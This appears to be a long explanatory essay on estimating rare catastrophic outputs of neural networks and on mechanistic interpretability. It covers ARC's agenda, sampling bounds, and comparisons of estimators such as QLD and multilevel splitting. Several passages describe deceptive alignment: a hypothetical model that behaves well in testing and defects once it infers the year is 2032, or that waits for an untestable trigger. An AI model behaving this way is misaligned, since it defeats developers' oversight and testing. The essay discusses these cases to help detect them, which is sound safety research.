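# The value of partial progress in estimating rare model outputs and in mechanistic interpretability

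## What rare-output estimation and mechanistic interpretability each try to deliver

Low probability estimation and mechanistic interpretability are two research programmes in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Low probability estimation tries to calculate how often a model will produce an output too rare to turn up in tests. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the internal parts that cause a model's behaviour. Both examine the inside of neural networks, the kind of program behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The result depends on the network's weights, millions to trillions of numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs score well. Nobody can simply read off from the weights how the network will treat a new input.

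### The quantity to estimate

The estimation problem has three ingredients. M is the model, a function that takes an input x and returns an output M(x). D is a distribution over inputs, meaning a rule that generates inputs at random with definite probabilities. C is a catastrophe detector, a procedure that looks at an output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The wanted quantity is

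E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D,

the average of the detector's verdicts over all the inputs that D might generate. Because each verdict is 0 or 1, this average equals the probability that a random input leads to a catastrophe. Models that answer partly at random fit the same mould. As Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, pointed out, one can treat the random bits as part of the input.

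A running example comes from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit where Hilton works and where much of this research began. In it, M is an AI engineering assistant, x is a project description, M(x) is the action the assistant suggests, and C flags any action that would cause large-scale harm. "Catastrophic" refers only to behaviour that must never occur, such as destroying all life on Earth, so a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not count.

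Nobody yet knows how to build a good C. The Alignment Research Center's default proposal is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as C, give it plenty of time to examine each action, and let it question M about the action. If this system catches catastrophic actions only occasionally, there is still a rate to estimate, but if it misses every action in some class, the estimate for that class will be zero however dangerous M is.

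### Why testing does not reveal the rate

The obvious method is to sample inputs from D, run the model on each, and count the catastrophes. If the true rate is p, the chance that N runs produce none is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the rate after N runs without a catastrophe, which is about 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers have long used the same rule, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for side effects that no participant in a trial has suffered.

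Ten thousand clean runs therefore put the limit at 3 in 10,000, but they give almost no information about how far below that limit the rate lies. A model that fails once in 100,000 runs would pass the test about 90% of the time, and one that fails once in a trillion would pass practically every time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) makes the same point with rates of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰, for which the observed frequency is nearly always exactly zero. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion clean runs, each checked by the detector.

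Ordinary safety tests can still give strong evidence about more common harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result, meaning no harmful outputs, should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. A clean result on 520 test prompts multiplies the odds of a 1 in 100 rate, compared with 1 in 200, by about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For 1 in 1,000 compared with 1 in 2,000, the factor is 0.77, which is weak evidence, since a factor of 1 would be none. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

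Those limits assume independent prompts from a fixed pool, and a skilled attacker can do better. Kaur gives an illustrative case in which an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure of that attack gives about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. This requires already having an attack that separates the two kinds of model that well.

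### Why failures this rare matter

The first reason is volume. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. ChatGPT received over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means 25,000 failures a day and a rate of 1 in a trillion means one failure in about 13 months, yet 10,000 tests without a failure would be consistent with either rate.

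*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that such failures exist. It tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, an automated judge found a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the model instead generated 10,000 random answers per request, the judge found at least one harmful answer for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase could be the judge's own error. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would raise about one false alarm per request, so detecting rare failures requires a false-alarm rate lower than the failure rate.

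The second reason is distribution shift, a change in the mix of inputs between testing and use. An input that D generates once in a billion draws can quickly become common if people discover that it works. This happens with jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a model's safety training.

The third is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while developers test it because it pursues other goals that it would act on later. In a toy example of Hilton's, a model works out the current year from the documents it receives, and behaves normally before 2032 but completely differently from then on. To trigger the failure, testers would have to forge documents from 2032, and a capable model could spot the inconsistencies. Hilton suggests forging a whole distribution of documents. The testers leave blank whatever they can't know, such as who is president, and fill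 the blanks at random, in the hope that some tiny fraction of the results would convince the model that it is 2032. They then need the failure rate over the distribution, but don't have to find the convincing documents.

A rough estimate might be enough for this purpose. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a benign model to take by chance, whereas a deceptive model will sometimes misjudge whether it is in a test and act. The two rates should therefore differ greatly, even if both are tiny. The Center acknowledges a gap in this argument in the same document. A deceptive model might be waiting for an input that the testers cannot construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve. The estimated rate over the testers' D could then be perfectly accurate but fail to show that the model is dangerous.

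### Two ways to do better than counting

Importance sampling draws inputs or outputs from a new distribution that makes the rare event more common, then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes a failing input a thousand times more likely than D does, each occurrence of that input counts for a thousandth as much. The corrected average is right in expectation, but the method only helps if samples from the new distribution include failures. Wu and Hilton observe that this makes the task at least as hard as finding a failing input.

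A mechanistic estimate is a number for some property of a model's behaviour that an algorithm deduces from the model's weights and structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference from sampling with a program that outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs, although a crude structural argument had predicted an average of 0. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no structural reason to expect more 1s would count those hundred and keep the predicted average of 0 for all other inputs, giving an estimate of 100 divided by the number of possible inputs.

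Mechanistic estimation has an advantage over sampling when the network's structure is informative. Suppose that C returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that analyzing the network establishes that the three are independent. Multiplying their probabilities gives a rate of 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million runs, while seeing them coincide would take around 10¹⁸. The estimate is only correct if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. ARC's working conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that suitable mechanistic estimators can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of compute.

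### The parts inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability works with activations, the numbers that a network's neurons produce while it processes an input. A feature is a pattern in these activations that represents a property of the input or of the model's computation, such as "this text is in French". A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a feature is usually a combination of many neurons. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out part of the computation.

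The 2032 example uses an invented circuit that is simpler than most circuits in real networks. Hilton imagines three neurons, one that checks the president's name and two that check other details, and a bad outcome that follows only if all three fire at once. A fourth neuron could add their signals, each of size 1, and fire only if the total exceeds 2.5, so all three must fire to activate it. Someone who found this circuit would know that the model can produce the bad outcome, even without a document that triggers it. Researchers could then use an estimation method to find how often each of the three neurons fires and whether they fire independently.

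One tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training rewards reconstructing the activations accurately and using few features at a time. The Alignment Research Center points out that if the training data contain no catastrophic inputs, the dictionary may lack the features that matter for catastrophe.

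A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement in the model's input is true. A successful probe proves that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

Steering tests more directly whether a model uses a representation, by changing the activations and observing the output. Angell and colleagues averaged a model's activations separately over safe and unsafe examples, took the difference, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was running. This made the model more likely to give harmful answers, without retraining. They then used the steered model as the altered distribution for importance sampling, making an interpretability tool part of a rare-event estimator.

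### What complete success would look like

Complete success in low probability estimation would give developers an estimate of the catastrophe rate that they could trust and train against. The usual remedy today is adversarial training, in which a red team of people or programs searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, and developers train the model to behave well on them. This can only correct failures that somebody finds. With a good estimator, developers could adjust the input distribution D to raise the estimated rate and adjust the model M to lower it, without anyone having to find a failing input. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the full plan: watch the model during training, record structure as it forms, give that record to the estimator as advice, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and optimise the model until the estimate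 is acceptably small. The plan still needs a realistic D and a sound definition of good behaviour, and the same essay says that ARC has spent very little time on either.

Complete success in mechanistic interpretability would be a full account of why a model acts as it does. Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* illustrates how far off that is with the example of GPT-5.6. Anyone can observe that the model solves most randomly generated mathematics problems, but nobody can predict its success rate by analysing how it works. Christiano argues that in physics or number theory, researchers eventually explain regularities of this kind. An equally good explanation of a neural network would let developers predict when its good behaviour will stop, for instance by showing that it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

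Christiano regards the more ambitious kind of interpretability as close to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own agenda, but the two differ over who or what is supposed to do the understanding. According to ARC, nearly all other interpretability research aims at a partial understanding that humans can hold, while ARC aims at a full understanding that an algorithm can use. ARC's explanations might be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a person, as long as the estimator can turn them into accurate numbers. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, however, ARC expects that it probably won't be able to find good explanations for every aspect of a model's behaviour, and proposes to concentrate on the behaviours that could be catastrophic. Someone must therefore specify the catastrophe beforehand. A person who reads part of a network's workings can find a danger that nobody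 had thought to specify, but this doesn't give them an estimate of its probability.

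## What half success means for an estimate and for an explanation

Neither programme is close to complete success, so for now their value depends on what partial results can be used for. Some kinds of incompleteness ruin an estimate but not an explanation.

### Four ways to fall short

A method can cover some mechanisms and miss others. A mechanism here is a chain of steps inside the network that leads from one kind of input to one kind of output, like the invented neurons that recognise the year 2032. Coverage is normally incomplete in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers usually study one behaviour at a time. Incomplete coverage also affects estimation, because an estimator must use default assumptions wherever it lacks information about the network's structure.

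A method can also produce a number that is wrong by a large factor. This is mainly a problem for estimates, since an explanation such as "this feature drives that output" contains no probability. How much the error matters depends on the decision. An estimator that was always a thousand times too low would still distinguish a failure rate of 1 in a million from 1 in a trillion, but it would be useless for checking whether a rate is below 1 in a million.

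Some measures of accuracy hide errors of this kind. The Alignment Research Center states its matching sampling principle in terms of squared error. For an event of small probability p, sampling with N runs has an expected squared error of about p/N. Always answering "zero" has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever N is below 1/p. With p at 10⁻⁹ and 10,000 runs, the error is 10⁻¹³ for sampling and 10⁻¹⁸ for the constant answer, so an answer that contains no information scores 100,000 times better. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a lock that opens on a single combination, where guessing that it never opens takes no work and is extremely accurate in absolute terms. The ratio between the estimate and the truth is a better measure for catastrophes, and an answer of zero is infinitely wrong by that measure.

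A mechanistic estimate can also fail by taking too much compute. Sampling can measure a rate of p with somewhat more than 1/p runs, so nobody needs a mechanistic estimate of a one-in-a-billion rate that takes as much compute as a hundred billion runs, however accurate it is. Sampling can't replace a circuit analysis, even one that takes a lot of compute, because counting outputs never reveals which component caused them.

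A method that needs a lot of compute can also leave parts of a model unexplained. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) describes how this might happen at ARC, where Matolcsi worked until January 2025. ARC planned at the time to explain a model piece by piece within a fixed compute budget. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory that connects the two. A search rewarded for simplifying its explanation might use up its budget deriving a theory of gravity before it reaches anything relevant to deception.

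In a 2026 comment on the essay, Christiano wrote that ARC no longer has to choose what to explain first. ARC now wants the explanation to capture all the structure the model has learned. The estimator handles the remaining detail by using more compute on each question. Christiano accepts that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious. The change also makes a half-finished explanation harder to interpret, because ARC no longer plans to explain the parts relevant to danger first.

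Finally, a method from either programme might work only on simple networks. Hilton's team, for instance, beat plain sampling with estimates from a model's internals, using transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with just one to four layers. Such a result establishes nothing about any deployed model, so its value depends on what it suggests about larger models.

Hilton has nevertheless argued, in the discussion of Matolcsi's essay, that the best case for ARC's work rests on an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expects it to be useful for something even if ARC had to change its intended applications. Matolcsi answered that the framework would also have to deal with brute facts learned from data, such as "Obama" following "Barack", which have no explanation inside the network.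 Hilton came to agree that no realistic alignment application could avoid this problem, which makes even the intermediate goal demanding.

### Which claims survive missing parts

There is a simple argument for expecting more from unfinished interpretability than from unfinished estimation. It has four premises:

1. A typical interpretability finding has the form "this component causes this behaviour". It is an existential claim, meaning that it asserts that at least one such mechanism exists.
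2. An existential claim stays true whatever the rest of the network turns out to contain.
3. The claim that would reassure a developer has the form "catastrophe is rarer than p". It is a universal claim, because it concerns everything the model might do.
4. The mechanisms that researchers have found place no limit on the probability of one that they have missed.

It follows that incomplete work can establish the first kind of claim but not the second.

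The second premise needs a qualification. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses a circuit from an image-recognition network in which an early curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one. The weights between them suggest that the early neuron excites the later one. But an undiscovered "anti-early curve detector" could cancel the signal, and this circuit's weights alone cannot rule that out. Researchers reasonably assume that no such neuron exists until somebody points one out. They can do better by switching the early neuron off and observing whether the later one changes. A claim that passes this test is secure for the inputs tested, but a claim that the early neuron causes the behaviour on every input would again be universal.

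Under the third premise, incomplete estimation can still be useful. If researchers have confirmed that one mechanism leads to catastrophe on a billionth of inputs, the total rate of catastrophe is at least 10⁻⁹, whatever else the network contains. Lower bounds are existential claims too, so an estimator that covers only some of the mechanisms can give good grounds for rejecting a model, but not for approving one.

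### A common cause and a rare cause

Suppose a model's catastrophes have exactly two causes, which never act on the same input. Cause A produces a catastrophe on 1 input in a billion (10⁻⁹) and cause B on 1 in a million (10⁻⁶). The true rate is 1.001 × 10⁻⁶. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, this would mean about 2,500 catastrophes a day, two or three of them from cause A.

An estimator that models only A gives an estimate of 10⁻⁹, about 1,000 times too low. Suppose an audit, an investigation meant to find hidden or unwanted goals and behaviours, also finds only A. The finding is true, and developers can act on it, but removing A prevents only about 1 in 1,000 of the failures, and about 2,500 a day continue.

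If the two rates are swapped, so that A has the rate of 10⁻⁶, the estimate is only 0.1% too low, and removing A prevents 99.9% of the failures. Both results improve because A, the part that the estimator and the audit found, now accounts for nearly all of the failure probability, not because either became more thorough.

Knowing only some of the mechanisms behind a rare failure can be more useful for estimating its probability than for preventing it. Suppose the known mechanisms account for a share s of the total probability of failure. An estimate based on them alone is too low by a factor of 1/s, and removing them leaves a fraction 1 − s of the failures. If s is 10%, the estimate is within a factor of ten of the true value, which may be good enough for an event this rare, but the repair leaves 90% of the failures. To cut the failure rate tenfold, researchers would have to find and remove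 mechanisms that account for 90% of it.

Nobody who has found only A knows s. Readers can understand the audit's report without it, but they need at least a rough value of s to tell whether the estimate of 10⁻⁹ is nearly right or wildly wrong.

The audit's finding may also matter for reasons that have little to do with A's rate. If A were a plan to deceive the developers, they might withdraw the whole model instead of patching one mechanism. And if a distribution shift made A the more common cause, it would still be true that A exists, even though the estimate would be out of date.

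### Estimates and bounds

The estimator described so far counts only known mechanisms and treats everything else as zero. Mechanistic estimators can instead include a best guess about whatever has not been analysed.

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, ARC illustrates this with a sum of twenty digits, the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Without calculating any roots, the best guess is 4.5 per digit, or 90 in total. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the second is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is exact.

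A bound based on the same partial knowledge is far less informative than the estimate. With two digits known and eighteen unknown, the total is only guaranteed to lie between 9 and 171. If the unknown digits behave like random ones, the estimate of 90 will be within about 12 of the truth roughly two times in three. It is this accurate because no single digit can add more than 9. An undiscovered cause of catastrophe has no comparable limit and could multiply the total by a thousand.

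Default assumptions can also make an estimate too high. ARC analyses a small network of logic gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. If FALSE would be a catastrophe, the actual catastrophe rate is zero. Someone who has noticed only that the last gate is an OR gate, which gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, would estimate a rate of 25%. Noticing a pattern in the NOT gates lowers this to about 22%. Also noticing that every AND gate in the top half matches an OR gate in the bottom half lowers it to zero, because one half then always computes the opposite of the other.

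ARC scores these explanations in bits. The score is the information in the explanation plus the surprise that remains given that explanation, so lower is better. With no explanation the score is 256 bits, and the three successive explanations score 107.25, 107.17 and 23. The second barely improves on the first, but the third depends on the second. So researchers can make real progress in understanding a network for some time before the score improves much.

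Another example from the Alignment Research Center shows how an estimator can go wrong by losing track of how two values are related. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes the same function again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, which they always do. But an estimator that models one layer at a time doesn't keep track of how the first answer depends on the input. It treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates the probability of a 1 as 0.5, when the true probability is 1. If the network instead output 1 when the answers differed, the true probability would be 0 and the estimate would still be 0.5.

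Bounds avoid such mistakes because they are calculated by assuming the worst about everything unexplained. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 one-layer transformers they had trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the models pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy whichever number gets the most attention. They used this to prove minimum accuracies, setting each part of the model that the explanation left out to whatever values would hurt performance most.

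The models' true accuracy averaged 99.92%. Gross and colleagues could establish this exactly by checking all 16.8 million possible inputs, which took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that used some of the models' structure took only about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy. A shorter proof, at about 2²¹ operations, guaranteed 70.2%, but some others of about that length guaranteed only 0.0003%. The true failure rate was therefore 0.08%, while the upper limits proven for it were about 4.7%, 30% and almost 100%.

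All of these bounds are correct. Incomplete understanding makes a bound looser but never false, so a universal claim can still be proved when parts of the explanation are missing, although it may be too weak to use. Gross and colleagues trace the looseness to small unexplained effects. Each is minor in practice, but the proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. ARC approximated these effects instead of bounding them, and its estimate for the same kind of model came much closer to the true accuracy. It regards provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long term.

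An example from Matolcsi shows how far apart an estimate and a bound can be for a rare event. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind all at once, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is (2 × 10⁻⁴)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. The three properties cannot coincide more often than any one of them occurs, so 2 × 10⁻⁴ is an upper bound, but the frequencies alone don't justify a lower one. Even this bound is reliable only if the frequencies are exact, and a true rate of 5 in 10,000 could easily produce two sightings in 10,000 samples.

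Even a partial correlation between the properties can spoil the estimate. If one in ten of the untrue prompts is also unnecessary, and one in ten of those is also unkind, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 250,000 times what it would be if the properties were independent. The sample would probably not reveal this, because it contains only two untrue prompts and there is an 81% chance that neither is unnecessary.

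This example is awkward for both programmes because the correlation comes from the people who write the prompts, so even a perfect account of the model's circuits might not include it. The Alignment Research Center proposes to learn about the inputs from data and use mechanistic analysis only for the model, because training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, whereas nothing has shaped the world to do so. This addresses the worry about deception, but learning about rare combinations still requires a lot of data.

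### Where the contrast weakens

Interpretability loses its advantage when someone uses it to argue that a model is safe. Like "catastrophe is rarer than p", "this model has no hidden goals" is a universal claim, and one overlooked circuit is enough to make it false. Even inspecting every component separately would not show that a model has no hidden goals. The Alignment Research Center considers analysing a model one neuron at a time, on the theory that a single neuron cannot be deceptive, but rejects this approach because deception would lie in how the components interact.

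The missing parts are also unlikely to be random. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing a model's activity on ordinary inputs. A tool that learns features by minimising its average error is unlikely to find this feature, even over a distribution that includes catastrophic inputs, because those inputs contribute so little to the average. An explanation that accounts for 99% of a model's ordinary activity could therefore account for almost none of its catastrophe rate, which is a problem for both audits and estimators.

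However, a guarantee may be too much to demand of an estimator. Accurate estimation is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Mathematicians often rely on estimates they cannot prove. For instance, they expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros because they know of no structure that would favour one digit over another. ARC wants the same kind of confidence about networks, based on a search for structure thorough enough that further surprises are unlikely. It also wants estimates to stay within any proven bounds, so that estimates and proofs can be used together.

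Whether such confidence is justified depends on how the unexplained remainder came about. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. A random input satisfies each clause of the formula with probability 7/8. If there are 100 clauses and they are independent, the chance of satisfying all of them is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. This is the right average for randomly generated formulas. If training had selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, the estimate could be far too low. ARC responds that the training process had to find that formula somehow, so an estimator that follows training could pick up the same information. It maintains that whenever a default assumption fails, some argument would reveal the failure, but someone must find that argument before it can improve the estimate.

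An estimate can still guide a decision if it leaves a wide enough margin for error. Suppose a developer will accept a catastrophe rate of up to 1 in a million for Matolcsi's model. The estimate that assumes independence, 8 × 10⁻¹², could be 125,000 times too low and the model would still pass. That margin is too small, because the modest overlap between untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts would raise the true rate to twice the limit.

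## How incomplete estimators err on small language models

Wu and Hilton ran the first experiment on low probability estimation in language models, using models small enough that the true probabilities could be found by brute force. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. They read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 48,262. For each input, the model gives every token a score, called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest score. The rare event was the model outputting one particular token, called the target.

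The inputs came from eight distributions. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another random English words, and a third "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. All eight generate each token independently of the others. For every model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens at random from those with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They found these probabilities by running the model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counting how often the model output each token.

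Each estimation method had a compute budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. With that budget, sampling would produce an event of probability 10⁻⁷ in only about one attempt out of 150.

Two of the four methods used importance sampling. The other two used what ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* calls activation extrapolation. They fit a probability distribution to numbers inside the model, then calculate how often the event would happen if that distribution were correct. The simpler one, Gaussian logit difference, records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit and fits a normal curve to the shortfall. The other is quadratic logit decomposition (QLD).

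Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat Gaussian logit difference. The Gaussian method was barely better than giving the best possible constant answer for every token.

### Where the error enters quadratic logit decomposition

QLD works as follows.

1. Run the model on n random inputs. For each, record the activation vector, a list of 512 numbers, from just before the final step that produces the logits.
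2. Whiten the vectors, which means changing coordinates so that every direction has the same spread and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that makes the target token win. If the activations followed a normal distribution, this would be the likeliest way for the target to win.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part a that lies along this direction and a remainder b.
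5. Pair every a with every b, including those from different inputs. This turns n real vectors into n² candidates.
6. Give as the estimate the share of candidates for which the target has the highest logit.

If n is 65,536, there are 4.3 billion candidates, as many as the runs used to compute the true answers. For each b, the algorithm works out which values of a would make the target win, then looks up how many of the sorted a values fall in that range, so it doesn't have to try every candidate.

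QLD is only partly a mechanistic estimator. It uses the model's final step exactly as it is, but relies on samples for everything before that step.

The fifth step is valid only if a and b are independent, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose four equally likely inputs give (a, b) values of (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the target wins if a + b is at least 4. Here a and b are uncorrelated, but when one is nonzero, the other is 0, so the target never wins. Pairing every a with every b gives 16 candidates. Only one of them, (2, 2), reaches 4, so the estimate is 1/16.

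Dependence can also make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 16 inputs, of which 12 give (0, 0) and the other four give (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2). The two parts are still uncorrelated, but their large values occur on the same inputs. The target wins on 1 input in 16, but recombination estimates 1 in 64.

More samples don't help with either problem. As n grows, the estimate converges to the probability the event would have if a and b were independent.

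### Estimates of exactly zero

The importance sampling methods don't rely on this assumption, but they have to find inputs on which the target has the highest logit. Independent token gradient importance sampling (here the gradient sampler) estimates how much each possible token in each position would raise the target's logit, then samples the tokens with larger estimated increases more often. It can't represent interactions between tokens, as when the target has the highest logit only if the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (the random-walk sampler) can represent them. It changes one token at a time and tends to keep changes that raise the target's logit. The gradient sampler did better on the smaller models and the random-walk sampler on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models depending more on interactions between tokens.

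If the search finds no input that triggers the target, the estimate is exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the experiment on the same models and distributions in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, and found that both samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

Importance sampling is unbiased (right on average over many repetitions), but nearly every individual estimate can be too low. For example, a method that returned zero in 99% of runs and 100 times the true value in the other 1% would be unbiased, but someone who ran it once would almost certainly conclude that the event never happens.

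ARC still preferred activation extrapolation, although it had performed worse in the comparison, because for some models, searching for inputs that produce a rare output is hopeless. For example, a model might output its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the model's output as random.

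### Scores that required the true answers

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is r − ln r − 1. It is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio, so the same relative error gives the same loss whether the true probability is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵. The loss is larger for an underestimate than for an overestimate by the same factor. It is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero.

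Since the importance samplers often returned zero, Wu and Hilton had to adjust the estimates before scoring them. They replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b and chose a, b and c to make the loss small. A positive b turns every zero into a small positive number. They chose the constants for each token using the other tokens' true probabilities.

Nobody would have those probabilities in deployment, because the method is supposed to estimate them. Besides removing zeros, the adjustment can also correct a consistent error. If a method's estimates are always 400 times too high, setting a to 1/400 corrects them perfectly. The published ranking therefore measures how accurate each method's estimates can be made by using many known probabilities to adjust them. It gives little indication of how far off the raw estimates are, or in which direction.

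Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that needs no such adjustment. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The factor in front makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio of p to q. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. The penalties are equal at α = 1.5, and above 1.5 the penalty for underestimates is larger. Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Calculating the score still requires the true probabilities, but they no longer alter the estimates.

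### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu also built a new estimator by adapting multilevel splitting, an older technique, to a model's activations. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary inputs. Each vector's score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target becomes the model's top token once the score reaches zero. The algorithm keeps the top 40% of vectors and copies them until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each copy by hundreds of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the score below the cut-off for that top 40%. The next round uses a higher cut-off.

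The estimate is the product of the survival rates. If the survival rate is 40% per round, an estimate of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds, and no round has to measure a rare event.

The random steps need a standard for which activations are plausible. Parulekar and Liu use a fitted distribution in which each whitened coordinate independently follows a Student-t curve, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal one. This reintroduces an independence assumption in another form, as they acknowledge. Their method estimates how often the target would score highest if activations followed the fitted distribution, and some of the activations it reaches might not correspond to any text.

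These are the average losses they found, where lower is better:

| Penalty | Layers | Gradient sampler | Random-walk sampler | QLD | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in both directions (α = 1.5) | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Heavier for underestimates (α = 2) | 1 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
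| | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, an estimate that is off by a factor of 10 has a loss of about 3. The loss rises to 16 for a factor of 100 and to 59 for a factor of 1,000.

Without the adjustment, Wu and Hilton's ranking reverses. QLD now beats both importance samplers on every model under either penalty, mostly because the samplers are now penalized for their estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code that had made it less accurate, which explains part of the change.

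Under equal penalties, multilevel splitting clearly outperforms QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models. The two methods nearly tie on the two-layer model only because of the hexadecimal inputs. Without them, the average loss on that model would be about 19 for multilevel splitting and 52 for QLD.

Multilevel splitting's advantage over QLD is concentrated among the rarest tokens, whose ground-truth probabilities are themselves uncertain. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ turns up about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate of its probability has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest occurrences, multilevel splitting no longer beat QLD consistently under equal penalties. For tokens that occurred at least 2,000 times (probabilities above roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷), QLD did better on the two-layer and four-layer models.

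Multilevel splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD. On the two-layer model, it does over a hundred times as much arithmetic per token as the gradient sampler. If the gradient sampler's arithmetic corresponds to the 65,536 runs in the original budget, multilevel splitting uses enough for more than seven million plain runs. Those runs would produce an event of probability 10⁻⁵ about 75 times, which is enough for a decent estimate by counting. So for the more common targets in this benchmark, multilevel splitting may have no advantage over ordinary sampling with the same amount of compute. An event of probability 10⁻⁹ would almost certainly not occur in seven million runs.

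### Which direction of error is safe

QLD performs best under the heavier penalty for underestimates because its errors are mostly overestimates. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its estimated failure rate is below 1 in a million. If the true rate is 1 in 100 million and the estimate is 400 times too high, the developer holds back an acceptable model and spends time looking for a problem that barely exists. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the estimate is 1,000 times too low, the developer releases a model whose failure rate is 100 times the limit. The second error is much worse, although the first might be repeated for every model the developer builds.

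A cautious developer might therefore prefer QLD even where multilevel splitting is more accurate. Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing an estimator to suit its use, and suggest much heavier penalties on underestimates for audits of catastrophic risk.

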